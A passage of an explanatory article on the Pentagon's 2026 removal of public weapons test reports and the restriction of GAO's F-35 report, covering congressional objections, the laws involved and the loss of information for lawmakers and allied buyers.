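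But it is a weak reason to remove old reports. Foreign governments have had years to copy them, and POGO found on 17 August that the files were still available on the department's website to anyone who had the addresses. POGO has since posted links to them. The removal therefore inconvenienced casual readers more than foreign intelligence services. The argument is stronger for future reports, but the director could already put sensitive findings in a classified version. The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future reports would be public.

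Warren and Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 August, asking him to restore the reports, reverse the cuts to the office and reply by 26 August. They argued that whenever the main report is restricted, the law requires a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". That passage requires the director to submit the version to Congress. POGO points to a second law that requires the department to make its reports to Congress available to the public. If POGO is right, sending the reports only to Congress would not satisfy both laws.

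The dispute predates the Trump administration. The department also kept the report off its public website in the 2000s, although reporters and the public could get printed copies. Tom Christie, a former director of the office, told the Center for Public Integrity that the reasoning was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online. Under President Biden, the department planned to give officials and lawmakers a fuller version than the public, and Warren objected then too, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. The department dropped that plan after a backlash. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for GAO and the Senate, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost most of their critical force by 2026.

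In July 2026 the department also blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling all of it controlled information. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) quotes a GAO official who said this had not happened in the office's two decades of F-35 reports. The two main public sources on the F-35's faults thus became unavailable within a month of each other.

American units can probably still get the reports, because service members carry the card, but a unit has to know that a report exists before it looks for one. Congress still has a right to the annual report. But Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, who told Military Times that lawmakers will have much less to work with when they decide how to buy weapons. Lawmakers also lose the help of reporters and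 outside analysts who used to read the reports closely.

Allied forces and foreign buyers lose more. A country considering an American air-defence system could previously read about its faults and ask the seller about them before signing a contract. It can still request test results through official channels, but it must now know what to ask for, and the government that answers also wants the sale to go ahead. An ally that already has the system may not learn that American testers have found a new limit unless someone decides to tell it.

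Congress may make the annual reports public again. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December has a section on their availability. Even if the reports become public, a crew would still need a separate notice with instructions on what to do.
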